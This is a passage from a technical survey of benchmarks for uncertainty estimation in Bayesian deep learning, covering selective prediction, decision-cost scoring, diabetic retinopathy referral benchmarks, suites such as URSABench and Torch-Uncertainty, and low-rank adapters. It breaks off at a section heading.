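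They had suspected the Gaussian prior, but the evidence from HMC on this is weaker. On the film reviews, three different priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%, and on both datasets a wide range of prior variances worked well. Those tests used unshifted data, where the choice of prior matters least. Cooling did help under shift, and at T = 0.001 HMC was about as robust to noise on MNIST as SGD. The argument about unvarying inputs predicts this, because cooling reduces the variance of t from α² to α²T. In the example with 100 edge pixels, the standard deviation of the change in activation would fall from 4.5 to 0.14.

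Augmentation explains most of the original cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10, but cold posteriors can still be useful. The most accurate network in the table used both augmentation and a temperature of 0.1. Its accuracy was 91.1%, compared with an average of 89.6% for a single chain of the HMC reference, which used no augmentation and fewer training images. A benchmark of fidelity has to leave out augmentation and fix the temperature at one, so it tests methods in a setting that few people would choose for the best predictions.

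## Testing uncertainty by the decisions it supports

An uncertainty estimate is useful if someone acts on it and gets a better outcome as a result. For example, a clinic might order a second test whenever the predicted probability of disease exceeds 5%. Standard scores measure this benefit only indirectly. Raising the predicted probability for a sick patient from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers the NLL, but the clinic would order the test either way. A benchmark can instead simulate the decision and measure its results.

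### Withholding uncertain cases and detecting errors

In selective prediction, a model passes its least certain cases to someone else. To score it, the benchmark removes the most uncertain share τ of the test examples, computes the accuracy on the rest, and repeats this for many values of τ. Plotting accuracy against τ gives the accuracy-rejection curve, and the area under it summarises accuracy across all rejection rates in one number. The curve is flat if uncertainty is unrelated to errors.

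Models B and C, from the section on familiar data, each classified 80 of 100 cases correctly, but only C was less confident in the cases it was more likely to get wrong. If a doctor takes over the 40 cases in which the model is least confident, accuracy on the remaining 60 rises to 95% with C but stays at about 80% with B. When accuracy on the remaining cases is plotted against the share handed to the doctor, the area under the curve is 0.915 for C and 0.80 for B.

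The area also depends on accuracy. If a model with accuracy a were more uncertain about every error than about any correct answer, its area would be a(1 − log a), which is 0.979 for a = 0.80. A model with 95% accuracy and useless uncertainty would get 0.95, more than C. A benchmark should therefore report accuracy without rejection next to the area.

Misclassification detection measures only the ranking. It uses the same AUROC as OOD detection, but to separate wrong predictions from correct ones instead of outside inputs from familiar ones. C scores 0.78 and B scores 0.5. However, each model is scored only on its own errors, so one that makes many obvious errors can outscore one that makes a few subtle ones. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found a case of this on ImageNet. EDL and PostNet, two evidential methods that train a single network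 to output a distribution over class probabilities, were considerably better than the others at detecting their own errors, but lost this advantage in selective prediction because they were less accurate.

### Errors with different costs

Suppose an unnecessary examination costs F and a missed disease costs M. For a patient with probability p of disease, examining costs (1 − p)F on average and not examining costs pM. Examining is therefore cheaper when

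p > c, where c = F/(F + M)

The usual cut-off of 0.5 is right only if both errors are equally harmful. If a missed disease is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary examination, the right cut-off is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Three models assess the same 100 patients, 20 of whom are sick. Each model gives ten of the sick patients a probability of 0.99. Model D gives the other 90 patients 0.11, which is about right on average, since ten of them are sick. Model E places the remaining ten sick patients in a group of 30, gives this group 0.33 and gives the other 60 patients 0.01. Model F forms the same groups as E but gives the group of 30 only 0.03. The costs in the table assume F = 1 and M = 20.

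| Model | Accuracy at cut-off 0.5 | AUROC for own errors | Unnecessary examinations | Missed cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 90% | 0.56 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| E | 90% | 0.89 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| F | 90% | 0.89 | 0 | 10 | 200 |

D and E are equally accurate, but D's decisions lead to four times the loss because its probabilities do not separate the 60 healthy patients from the doubtful ones. F ranks the patients by uncertainty in the same order as E, so the two score the same on selective prediction and misclassification detection. F's decisions still lead to ten times the loss of E's because its probabilities are too low. Recalibration could give F the same probabilities as E, but it would not help D.

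Bayesian averaging affects this choice only through the averaged probability. If two posterior samples give a patient probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, the best action is the same as if both gave 0.05. Separating data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty matters for other decisions, such as whether to collect more training examples.

### Referring retinal scans to a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark in which a network diagnoses retinal scans and refers the uncertain ones to a doctor. The data come from a Kaggle competition with 35,126 training and 53,576 test scans, about 19% of which show sight-threatening disease. A second test set, APTOS, comes from India and differs in equipment and patient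 population.

Filos and colleagues trained each method nine times, using networks with about 2.5 million parameters. They gave the network for diagonal variational inference fewer channels to keep its means and standard deviations within the same parameter budget. Every method except random referral ranked the scans by predictive entropy or an equivalent measure. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the scans that were not referred.

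| Method | Kaggle, none referred | Kaggle, half referred | APTOS, none referred | APTOS, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random referral | 84.2 | 84.8 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Point estimate | 84.2 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| Diagonal variational inference | 84.3 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 81.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 87.1 |

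Without referral, the methods are about equally accurate on the Kaggle scans, so most of the difference after referral comes from their uncertainty estimates. If a clinic refers half of 1,000 such scans, about 70 of the remaining 500 diagnoses are wrong with the point estimate, compared with 44 with Monte Carlo dropout and 38 with the ensemble of dropout networks. The point estimate and Monte Carlo dropout use the same trained weights, so averaging over dropout masks explains the whole difference between them. On the Indian scans, the point estimate's uncertainty was almost useless for choosing which scans to refer.

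Accuracy is a lenient measure here because labelling every Kaggle scan healthy would be correct 80.8% of the time. Filos and colleagues also report the AUROC for separating diseased from healthy eyes among the scans not referred to a doctor. With half the Kaggle scans referred, the AUROC was 84.9% for the point estimate, 87.2% for the deep ensemble and 87.8% for Monte Carlo dropout. The errors are about one percentage point, so the order of the last two is uncertain. Neither measure includes the cost of the doctor's time or treats a missed disease as worse than a false alarm.

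The benchmark was also a response to the UCI datasets, which are small tables with 4 to 16 input variables. Researchers commonly used them to test Bayesian networks with a single layer of 50 units. Filos and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison on these datasets in which variational inference had an average rank of 7.5 and Monte Carlo dropout was second to last, with an average rank of 12.1. Because dropout did better on the scans, they suspect that some methods overfit their uncertainty to the small datasets. But in the UCI results they reprint from other papers, dropout has a better log-likelihood than variational inference on seven of nine datasets. The UCI rankings apparently depend on who implemented and tuned the methods, which is an equally good reason to distrust them.

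Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) extended this work in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, using more inference methods and a ResNet-50, which has about ten times as many parameters as the earlier network. They tried over 400 hyperparameter configurations and evaluated each method on at least six seeds. Each of their two tasks tests a different kind of shift.

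| Task | Training scans | Familiar test scans | Shifted test scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 33,545, with at most moderate disease | 40,727 | 3,524, with severe or proliferative disease |
| Country | 35,126, from the Kaggle collection | 42,670 | 2,929, from India |

Every shifted scan in the severity task shows disease, so accuracy on these scans alone is the share of cases detected, and a model that called every scan diseased would score 100%. Band and colleagues also test a mixture of familiar and shifted scans, which is needed to see whether a model refers the right patients. They expect a good model to classify severe cases correctly but with increased uncertainty. In the mixture, such a model would use up referrals on patients it diagnoses correctly. Its uncertainty would suit OOD detection, which rewards uncertainty about anything unfamiliar, but not selective prediction, which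 rewards uncertainty about likely errors.

### Whether one estimate serves every task

Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether posterior samples separate data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty. They trained 18 methods on ImageNet, starting from a pretrained ResNet-50, and ran the best settings of each with five seeds. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions, so the entropy formula from the first section can split their uncertainty into these two parts. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. An image with high data uncertainty therefore almost always had high knowledge uncertainty too.

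Part of this correlation is real, because ImageNet contains fewer examples of ambiguous images, so networks learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. The softmax probably contributes to the rest. If two samples in a two-class problem have logits of 3 and 5, the data part of the uncertainty is 0.116 and the knowledge part is 0.009. Moving the logits towards zero, to −1 and 1, leaves the disagreement between them unchanged but raises the data part to 0.582 and the knowledge part to 0.111.

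The best method depended on the task. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, was best at detecting slightly corrupted images. It was trained on corruptions of exactly this strength, and its lead disappeared on stronger ones. Its scores were unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, while the scores of almost all other methods had a rank correlation with this disagreement of between 0.37 and 0.46. For detecting errors, most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of the point estimate's.

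These results suggest using different uncertainty estimates for different purposes. The Mahalanobis score and the ordinary network's uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.15, far below that of any pair of estimates from the entropy formula. The tests are imperfect, though, because corruption such as blur can make an image truly ambiguous. A method that assigns higher data uncertainty to such an image is not necessarily wrong.

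### Comparing ways to represent uncertainty

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library and a benchmark that includes alternatives to posterior samples. One alternative is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are possible under the model. The credal wrapper, for example, takes the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gives each class and includes every distribution within these limits. It measures knowledge uncertainty as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set.

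The table shows some of the ImageNet results, averaged over three runs. The selective prediction scores are areas under the accuracy-rejection curve, based on total uncertainty. The OOD detection scores are AUROCs, based on knowledge uncertainty where the method provides it. "Near" datasets contain images similar to ImageNet's but from other classes, while "far" datasets contain textures and wildlife photographs.

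| Method | Selective prediction | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Variational inference | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
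| EDL | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |

The deep ensemble and the credal wrapper use the same ten trained networks, so any difference in their results comes from how they combine the members' predictions. The credal wrapper was better at OOD detection but slightly worse at selective prediction. Mucsányi and colleagues also found that the point estimate is hard to beat at selective prediction.

Changing the formula for uncertainty can matter as much as changing the method. Hofman and colleagues replaced entropy with a measure based on the top class alone, whose knowledge part is zero whenever all samples choose the same class. On NINCO, one of the near datasets, the deep ensemble's AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.780 and BatchEnsemble's from 0.818 to 0.550. They describe the formulas as nearly interchangeable for selective prediction, but on ImageNet the choice of formula changed whether Monte Carlo dropout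 or Laplace did better. With entropy, dropout had a lower (better) area under the error curve than Laplace (7.95 against 8.43), but with the top-class measure it had a higher one (8.50 against 7.77).

Active learning provides a direct test of knowledge uncertainty. The model repeatedly chooses which unlabelled examples to label next, and the benchmark averages its accuracy over the rounds. On a synthetic five-class tabular dataset, an ordinary network reached 0.875 with randomly chosen examples and 0.890 when it chose those with the smallest gap between its top two predicted probabilities. A deep ensemble reached 0.857 using total uncertainty and 0.783 using knowledge uncertainty, both below the ordinary network's result with random choice. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble reached 0.843 with either measure, compared with 0.815 for the ordinary network's best strategy. Much of this gain came from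 the ensemble's higher accuracy, since it matched the ordinary network's best result even with randomly chosen examples.

Hofman and colleagues conclude that no method is best at everything, but deep ensembles are consistently among the best. When compute is limited, they recommend DDU, which models the density of a single network's features. The ImageNet results only partly support this recommendation, because DDU was much worse than the point estimate at detecting near-OOD images.

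### What standard scores assume about decisions

If the aim is better decisions, a score should rank models by the quality of the decisions they lead to. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*. They take a family of decisions, such as all yes–no decisions with different losses, and give each decision a weight. They call a score decision-aligned if, for some choice of weights, it always ranks models in the same order as their weighted average loss.

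For yes–no decisions, one can scale the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a missed case 1 − c. The best cut-off is then c itself. A sick patient with predicted probability p incurs the cost 1 − c at every cut-off from p to 1 and no cost below p. Giving every cut-off a weight of 2 yields

∫ 2(1 − c) dc from p to 1 = (1 − p)²

which is the Brier score. With weights of 1/(c(1 − c)), the integral becomes −log p, the NLL. Accuracy puts all the weight on c = 0.5.

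Schneider and colleagues call all three sets of weights pathological. Accuracy counts both kinds of error as equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine. The NLL gives a cut-off of 0.001 about 250 times the weight of 0.5, although at such extremes one kind of error is almost harmless and the same action is nearly always right. The Brier score weights all cut-offs equally. This criticism is weaker than the other two, since equal weights are reasonable for someone who knows nothing about how harmful each error is.

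No set of weights reproduces ECE, because each prediction's effect on ECE depends on the other predictions in its bin, while the loss from a decision about one patient does not depend on other patients. The same objection applies to the area under the accuracy-rejection curve and to the AUROC for misclassification. For example, models E and F are identical on both measures, but their decision losses differ tenfold.

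Schneider and colleagues propose choosing the weights openly. Their prior-weighted utility metrics are proper scoring rules that average the loss over a family of decisions, giving more weight to the losses that seem plausible in practice. Because no single family covers every use, they recommend reporting several, including one for choosing the k most promising cases from a list. URSABench already includes a task that measures decision loss, but they consider its scenario too artificial to predict results elsewhere.

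In tests with ten classification and ten regression models, each on five datasets, the new metrics agreed best with the decisions they were built for, which is largely true by construction. A more demanding test involved a wind farm that sells electricity a day ahead and pays a penalty if it delivers too much or too little. Kendall's rank correlation between each score's ranking of the models and their ranking by profit was −0.16 for the NLL, −0.24 for ECE and 0.16 for the two new metrics. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.16 means that the metric and profit rank 58% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The range across repeated tests also included negative values. The usual scores can therefore be poor guides to profit, but the experiment only weakly supports the replacements. Schneider and colleagues report better agreement in two further cases,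 credit approval and peer-to-peer lending.

### When the future use is unknown

The designers of a general benchmark usually do not know what decisions people will make with the models. One hospital may consider a missed disease ten times as bad as a false alarm, and another a hundred times. Any set of weights would suit one hospital better than the other, whereas the NLL and the Brier score have standard definitions that allow comparison across studies. Both scores are also strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities give the best expected score, and those probabilities lead to the best decision however the errors are weighted. But real models never reach the true probabilities, and which of two imperfect models is better can depend on the use.

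Schneider and colleagues mention an existing alternative, the Murphy diagram, which plots the average loss against the cut-off c and so doesn't require a choice of weights. If one model's curve is never above another's, it is at least as good for every yes–no decision, and the NLL and the Brier score can't rank it lower. E has this advantage over both D and F, but the curves of D and F cross. F has the lower average loss when a missed disease is counted as between about 32 and 99 times as bad as an unnecessary examination, because it spares 60 healthy patients the examination without missing anyone. D has the lower average loss when the ratio is between about 8 and 32, where F misses ten sick patients.

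A benchmark can support both kinds of user by reporting a proper score for general comparison and publishing each model's predicted probabilities for every test example. A hospital that knows its own loss for each decision and outcome can then compute the expected loss without retraining the models.

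## What the comprehensive benchmark suites measure

Most of the studies described so far focus on one or two properties, such as calibration under shift or closeness to HMC. A comprehensive suite tests the same trained models on many properties, so users can see each method's trade-offs. Vadera and colleagues built URSABench (Uncertainty, Robustness, Scalability and Accuracy Benchmark) for this purpose. A first version appeared at a workshop in 2020 and a larger one in 2022. Its rankings are out of date, since it predates IVON and contains no transformers, but it is still a good example of how a suite's design shapes its results.

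### From tuning to posterior samples

URSABench tests image classifiers at three scales.

| Scale | Training data | Networks | Samples per posterior | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | MNIST | Two hidden layers of 200 units | 100 | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST) |
| Medium | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, WideResNet-28-10 | 50 | House numbers (SVHN), photographs (STL-10) |
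| Large | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 6 | Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) |

The methods are an SGD point estimate, Monte Carlo dropout, SGLD, stochastic gradient HMC, the cyclical versions of these two samplers, SWAG and subspace sampling. Full HMC runs only on MNIST. SWAG and dropout are weaker than their names suggest, because SWAG uses only the diagonal part of its covariance and the CIFAR and ImageNet networks apply dropout only before the last layer.

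Vadera and colleagues start by tuning the methods, arguing that a meaningful comparison needs suitable settings for every combination of method, network, dataset and task. On MNIST, they gave each method up to 200 trials of Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next settings to try. On CIFAR, they took settings from earlier papers or searched near them, so the methods did not all get the same tuning. This may have hurt SWAG, whose accuracy with the wide network on CIFAR-100 was 71.0%, compared with 80.6% for the point estimate. SWAG draws its samples around an average of good SGD weights, so a loss of almost ten points suggests unsuitable settings or a fault in the implementation. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, SWAG was slightly more accurate than SGD.

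For the residual networks, inference with every method starts from a trained SGD solution. This saves time but puts the plain samplers at a disadvantage, because they leave their starting mode less easily than the cyclical ones. The CIFAR results suggest that the plain samplers stayed close to that mode. SGLD had an average NLL of 0.620, hardly better than the point estimate's 0.625. With the wide network on CIFAR-10, stochastic gradient HMC had an NLL of 0.140 whether it averaged 12 samples or 50.

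### How the composite scores work

On familiar test data, the suite computes accuracy, NLL, the Brier score and ECE. The paper defines multiclass ECE as an average over all classes, but its results can't come from this formula. The absolute errors in one image's class probabilities add up to at most 2, so with 100 classes the average can't exceed 0.02. The paper lists values up to 0.148 for CIFAR-100, so these are probably ordinary top-class ECE.

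Two composite scores summarise the uncertainty tests. The robustness score measures OOD detection. For each network and training set, it is

robustness = ½ (mean AUROC using knowledge uncertainty + mean AUROC using total uncertainty)

where each mean runs over the outside datasets. For HMC on MNIST, knowledge uncertainty gives AUROCs of 0.966 and 0.968 on the two outside datasets, and total uncertainty gives 0.946 and 0.948, so the robustness score is 0.957. The uncertainty score measures how well a model detects its own errors. It averages three AUROCs, which rank the predictions by knowledge uncertainty, total uncertainty and confidence. The medium-scale results then average each score over the four combinations of network and dataset.

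These averages combine very different results. With ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, cyclical stochastic gradient HMC had an AUROC of 0.960 on house numbers but only 0.692 on STL-10, using total uncertainty. Nine of the ten STL-10 classes are also CIFAR-10 classes, so correctly recognising an STL-10 cat with high confidence lowers a model's score. ImageNet-Sketch has the same problem because its sketches show the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet. Accuracy and calibration under shift would be more informative for these datasets, but URSABench does not measure them, so its robustness score covers only part of robustness.

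The main results give no composite scores for the point estimate, because it has no knowledge uncertainty. This omission makes the averaging methods look more necessary than they are. On ImageNet, the point estimate's total uncertainty detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.851 to 0.858 for the other methods. A separate comparison for small devices gives the point estimate a robustness score of 0.835 on ImageNet, compared with 0.804 for dropout. But only dropout's score includes knowledge uncertainty, and it rises to 0.837 when based on total uncertainty alone.

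### The decision-cost task

URSABench also has a task that penalizes some errors more than others. For MNIST, Vadera and colleagues removed 99% of the training examples of the digits 3 and 7 and retrained every model. Missing a 3 or 7 carries 1,000 times the penalty of a false alarm. Each image gets the label with the lowest expected penalty under the model's probabilities, and the score is the penalty these labels incur on the test set. By the cut-off formula from the previous section, an image should be labeled a 3 once the probability of a 3 exceeds about 0.1%. The score therefore depends on very small probabilities, which hardly affect accuracy.

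All eight methods had accuracies between 98.2% and 98.6% on ordinary MNIST, but their decision costs ranged from 3,809 for subspace sampling to 15,236 for dropout. The point estimate had the second-best NLL and the second-worst decision cost, 8,972. Some costs varied a lot between the five trials. Cyclical stochastic gradient HMC had a mean of 4,824 and a standard deviation of 1,855, so the order of the better methods is uncertain.

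The larger versions of the task, which use models trained on the full data, are less informative. On CIFAR, missing certain types of vehicle has ten times the cost of any other error. Vadera and colleagues consider the task useful because its costs correlate with NLL and accuracy, but a task that ranks methods the same way as accuracy adds little information. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, ranking the ten methods by cost instead of accuracy changes only the order of adjacent methods.

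On ImageNet, the penalty for misclassifying an image is 100 if it belongs to one of nine selected classes and 0.1 otherwise. The point estimate's total penalty was 7,431, and the best sampler's was 6,773. If the test set has the usual 50 images per class, this difference is equivalent to only six or seven of the 450 images in the nine classes.

### What the better scores cost

The table gives the average results over the four CIFAR combinations. Higher is better for accuracy, robustness and uncertainty.

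| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Robustness | Uncertainty | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, SGD | 0.861 | 0.625 | – | – | 12,866 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.872 | 0.554 | 0.775 | 0.914 | 25,733 |
| SGLD | 0.863 | 0.620 | 0.781 | 0.908 | 51,117 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | 0.866 | 0.599 | 0.777 | 0.905 | 51,466 |
| Cyclical SGLD, 9 samples | 0.876 | 0.484 | 0.802 | 0.911 | 51,117 |
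| Cyclical SGLD, 50 samples | 0.881 | 0.453 | 0.819 | 0.919 | 230,155 |
| Cyclical stochastic gradient HMC, 50 samples | 0.880 | 0.446 | 0.812 | 0.917 | 231,441 |
| Subspace sampling | 0.869 | 0.482 | 0.804 | 0.901 | 98,696 |
| SWAG, diagonal | 0.824 | 0.735 | 0.759 | 0.885 | 75,544 |

Cyclical SGLD with 50 samples lowered the NLL from 0.625 to 0.453, but training took 64 hours instead of 3.6. With nine samples, it reached 0.484 in 14 hours, achieving about four-fifths of the improvement in less than a quarter of the time. The training times are estimates based on the average time per epoch.

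The table doesn't include a deep ensemble for comparison. The time needed for nine cyclical samples is enough to train four separate networks, and the time for 50 is enough to train almost 18. Without ensemble results, the table can't show whether cyclical sampling is a good use of that computation. URSABench also has no temperature-scaling baseline. More than half of the improvement in average NLL came from ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where the point estimate had an ECE of 0.148. A fitted temperature might have achieved much of this gain with almost no extra computation.

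The gains on ImageNet were small. Accuracy rose from 0.760 for the point estimate to 0.771 for the cyclical samplers, and NLL fell from 0.962 to 0.910 at best. The reported 45,675 seconds for cyclical SGLD cover 21 epochs of sampling but not the original training, because all methods started from a pretrained network. Vadera and colleagues suggest that a practitioner might choose the point estimate in this case.

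They also measured prediction on a Jetson TX2, the small device that could hold only 12 of the 50 wide residual networks. On CIFAR-10, averaging the predictions of these 12 took 12 times as long as running one network and gave an NLL of 0.140, compared with 0.138 for the point estimate. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, dropout improved NLL from 1.302 to 1.006 but took ten times as long to predict.

Vadera and colleagues acknowledge that their reported training times exclude tuning. For cyclical stochastic gradient HMC on MNIST, the final run took 18 minutes. If each of the 200 permitted trials took as long, tuning would take 62 hours. The medium- and large-scale results lack error estimates, unlike the small-scale ones. Neither version of URSABench includes tests with adversarial inputs, although the 2020 paper announced them as future work.

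### Conflicting advice on the best sampler

The 2022 paper's text contradicts its results in places. Its section on CIFAR recommends SGLD and stochastic gradient HMC for detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs. Its final discussion instead recommends the cyclical versions, and the CIFAR results support that choice. Cyclical SGLD with nine samples beats plain SGLD on both composite scores with the same training time, and the version with 50 samples does better still. On ImageNet, the plain samplers have better uncertainty scores, but by at most 0.004.

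The first recommendation probably comes from the 2020 paper, which contains almost the same sentence. In that paper's results, SGLD and stochastic gradient HMC did have the best uncertainty scores, 0.916 each, compared with 0.912 and 0.898 for the cyclical versions. Vadera and colleagues then reran the samplers for the 2022 paper, with a prior standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1 for SGLD. SGLD's NLL rose from 0.524 to 0.620 while dropout's stayed at 0.554, so SGLD fell behind dropout. Changing the settings within one suite can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods.

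On average, 50 cyclical samples do better than nine on all four quality scores, contrary to the claim in the CIFAR section that nine do better overall. The claim does hold for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where cyclical SGLD had an NLL of 0.858 with nine samples and 0.902 with 50.

### Uncertainty Baselines

*Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) mainly addresses poor tuning. It notes that later re-examinations of published work often find a simpler baseline to be the best method, because the original experiments had flaws or too little tuning. In response, it offers a maintained collection of strong implementations that researchers can copy and modify. Each baseline is a complete program whose default settings reproduce its best result. The collection also includes trained models and records of the training runs.

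In 2021, Uncertainty Baselines contained 83 baselines across 19 methods and nine tasks, with at least five metrics per task. The data included images, text and tables, and the networks ranged from small ones to BERT, an early transformer for text. The ImageNet models were also tested on three shifted versions of the test set. Nado and colleagues plotted the accuracy and calibration of eight of these models without naming them, because they wanted to illustrate the collection rather than rank the methods. The rankings are on leaderboards in the repository.

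For the retinopathy benchmark, each method got 50 tuning trials over a wide range of settings and another 50 over a narrower range around the best values. Each method was then retrained on the combined training and validation data, using the settings with the best validation AUC. The tuning procedure and results are published in full, so readers can see how much tuning each method received, which URSABench does not report for CIFAR. For most other tasks, though, the tuning follows each method's original paper, so its thoroughness may vary.

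Results from one suite can't fill the gaps in the other. Uncertainty Baselines covers 19 methods and nine tasks but lacks at least half of the 171 possible combinations. It has 11 methods for CIFAR but only three for CLINC, a set of requests to a digital assistant. Its image baselines include deep ensembles, variational inference and BatchEnsemble but no stochastic gradient samplers, SWAG or Laplace approximation. Dropout is the only averaging method with ImageNet results in both suites. Comparing a deep ensemble from one suite with a cyclical sampler from the other would mix the effect of the method with differences in training.

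### Newer suites

*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) brings most of these methods into one library, including stochastic gradient samplers, SWAG, Laplace approximations, dropout, variational inference and several types of ensemble. The library has 26 quality metrics and 27 datasets, and counts parameters and arithmetic operations. Users can combine methods, for example into an ensemble of Laplace approximations.

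During training, the library can save the best version of a network for each metric. The training curves of Guo and colleagues showed that NLL can get worse while accuracy still improves, so a benchmark that keeps only the most accurate version may put some methods at a disadvantage on calibration.

For ImageNet, Lafage and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer three times and combined the results into a deep ensemble. They also tested two kinds of ensemble that need less computation. A packed ensemble divides one network into several narrower ones, and MIMO trains one network to classify several inputs at once. In the table, coverage is the percentage of images the model can classify if it rejects uncertain ones to keep its error rate at 5%.

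| Model | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE | Coverage (%) | Near OOD, AUROC (%) | Far OOD, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.67 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 64.15 | 77.96 | 90.75 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.19 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 67.58 | 78.76 | 92.05 |
| Deep ensemble with temperature scaling | 82.19 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 67.92 | 77.99 | 91.18 |
| Packed ensemble | 79.23 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 62.01 | 76.38 | 89.84 |
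| MIMO | 80.59 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 65.67 | 78.05 | 89.13 |

The deep ensemble was better than the single network on every measure except calibration. Temperature scaling corrected the deep ensemble's calibration but made out-of-distribution detection slightly worse, which is possible because there are more than two classes. The packed ensemble did worse than the single network on nearly every measure.

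This test omits the library's samplers and its SWAG, Laplace and variational methods, so their presence in the library is no evidence that they work well at this scale. In a second test, which involved labelling every pixel in driving scenes, BatchEnsemble produced the worst segmentation of the seven methods but the fewest false alarms when detecting 95% of unfamiliar (OOD) pixels.

The *probly* library of Hofman and colleagues adds data in which many people labelled each image. The spread of their answers approximates the true class probabilities, so researchers can check data uncertainty directly. One test covers conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's output into a set of classes that contains the right one at a chosen rate. On images of mouse bones with three classes and a target of 90%, the simplest method reached 90.0% on average. But the set contained at least 90% of the annotators'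 answers for only 74% of the images. Another method raised this share to 79% by using larger sets, averaging 1.82 classes instead of 1.46.

### Which suites are current and what they cover

Of the four suites, Torch-Uncertainty and *probly* have the best evidence of recent development. Lafage and colleagues described their library as still under development in November 2025. Hofman and colleagues call theirs a living code base and demonstrate a model that uses both libraries. Their 2026 survey of uncertainty software also lists Uncertainty Baselines but omits URSABench. Neither the survey nor the 2021 and 2022 papers establish whether the two older suites still get updates, so it is safest to treat both as archives unless their repositories show recent changes.

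The final table compares the four suites with three more specialised benchmarks from earlier sections. A dash means the property is not among the benchmark's main scores. None of the benchmarks covers every column, and the two that measure posterior fidelity have no decision task. Measuring all of these properties requires running the same trained models through several suites. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* is a more suitable starting point for fine-tuned language models.

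| Suite | Accuracy | Calibration | Shift | OOD detection | Decisions | Posterior fidelity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URSABench | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Error detection, unequal costs | – | Training time, latency |
| Uncertainty Baselines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some tasks | Selective prediction | – | Latency |
| Torch-Uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Datasets supplied | Yes | Selective prediction | – | Parameters, operations |
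| *probly* | Yes | Metrics supplied | – | Yes | Selective prediction, active learning | – | – |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Retinopathy benchmarks | Yes | – | Yes | – | Referral to a doctor | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2021 competition | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |

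## Benchmarking Bayesian fine-tuning of large pretrained models

The suites in the previous section mostly test image classifiers. Many people who need uncertainty estimates now start from a language model with billions of weights and fine-tune it on their own small dataset. Computing a posterior over all the weights is impractical, so researchers put a distribution only on the few parameters that fine-tuning changes.

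### Low-rank adapters

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains two small matrices beside them. For a layer with weight matrix W₀, d inputs and n outputs, the new weights are

W = W₀ + BA

where A has r rows and d columns, B has n rows and r columns, and the rank r is small. The adapter computes r weighted sums of the layer's input and uses them to add r patterns to its output.

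A 4,096 by 4,096 layer has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, A and B have 32,768 entries each, so fine-tuning trains 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the original count. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and training memory by a factor of three. Adding BA to W₀ after training lets the fine-tuned model run as fast as the original.

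Adapters also greatly reduce the storage an ensemble needs. Rank-8 adapters for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 contain about 6 million numbers (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023, *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*). At two bytes per number, ten sets of adapters take about 120 MB, whereas ten copies of the model would take 140 GB. Each prediction still needs ten forward passes, because every set changes the activations throughout the network.

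### Four ways to put a distribution on an adapter

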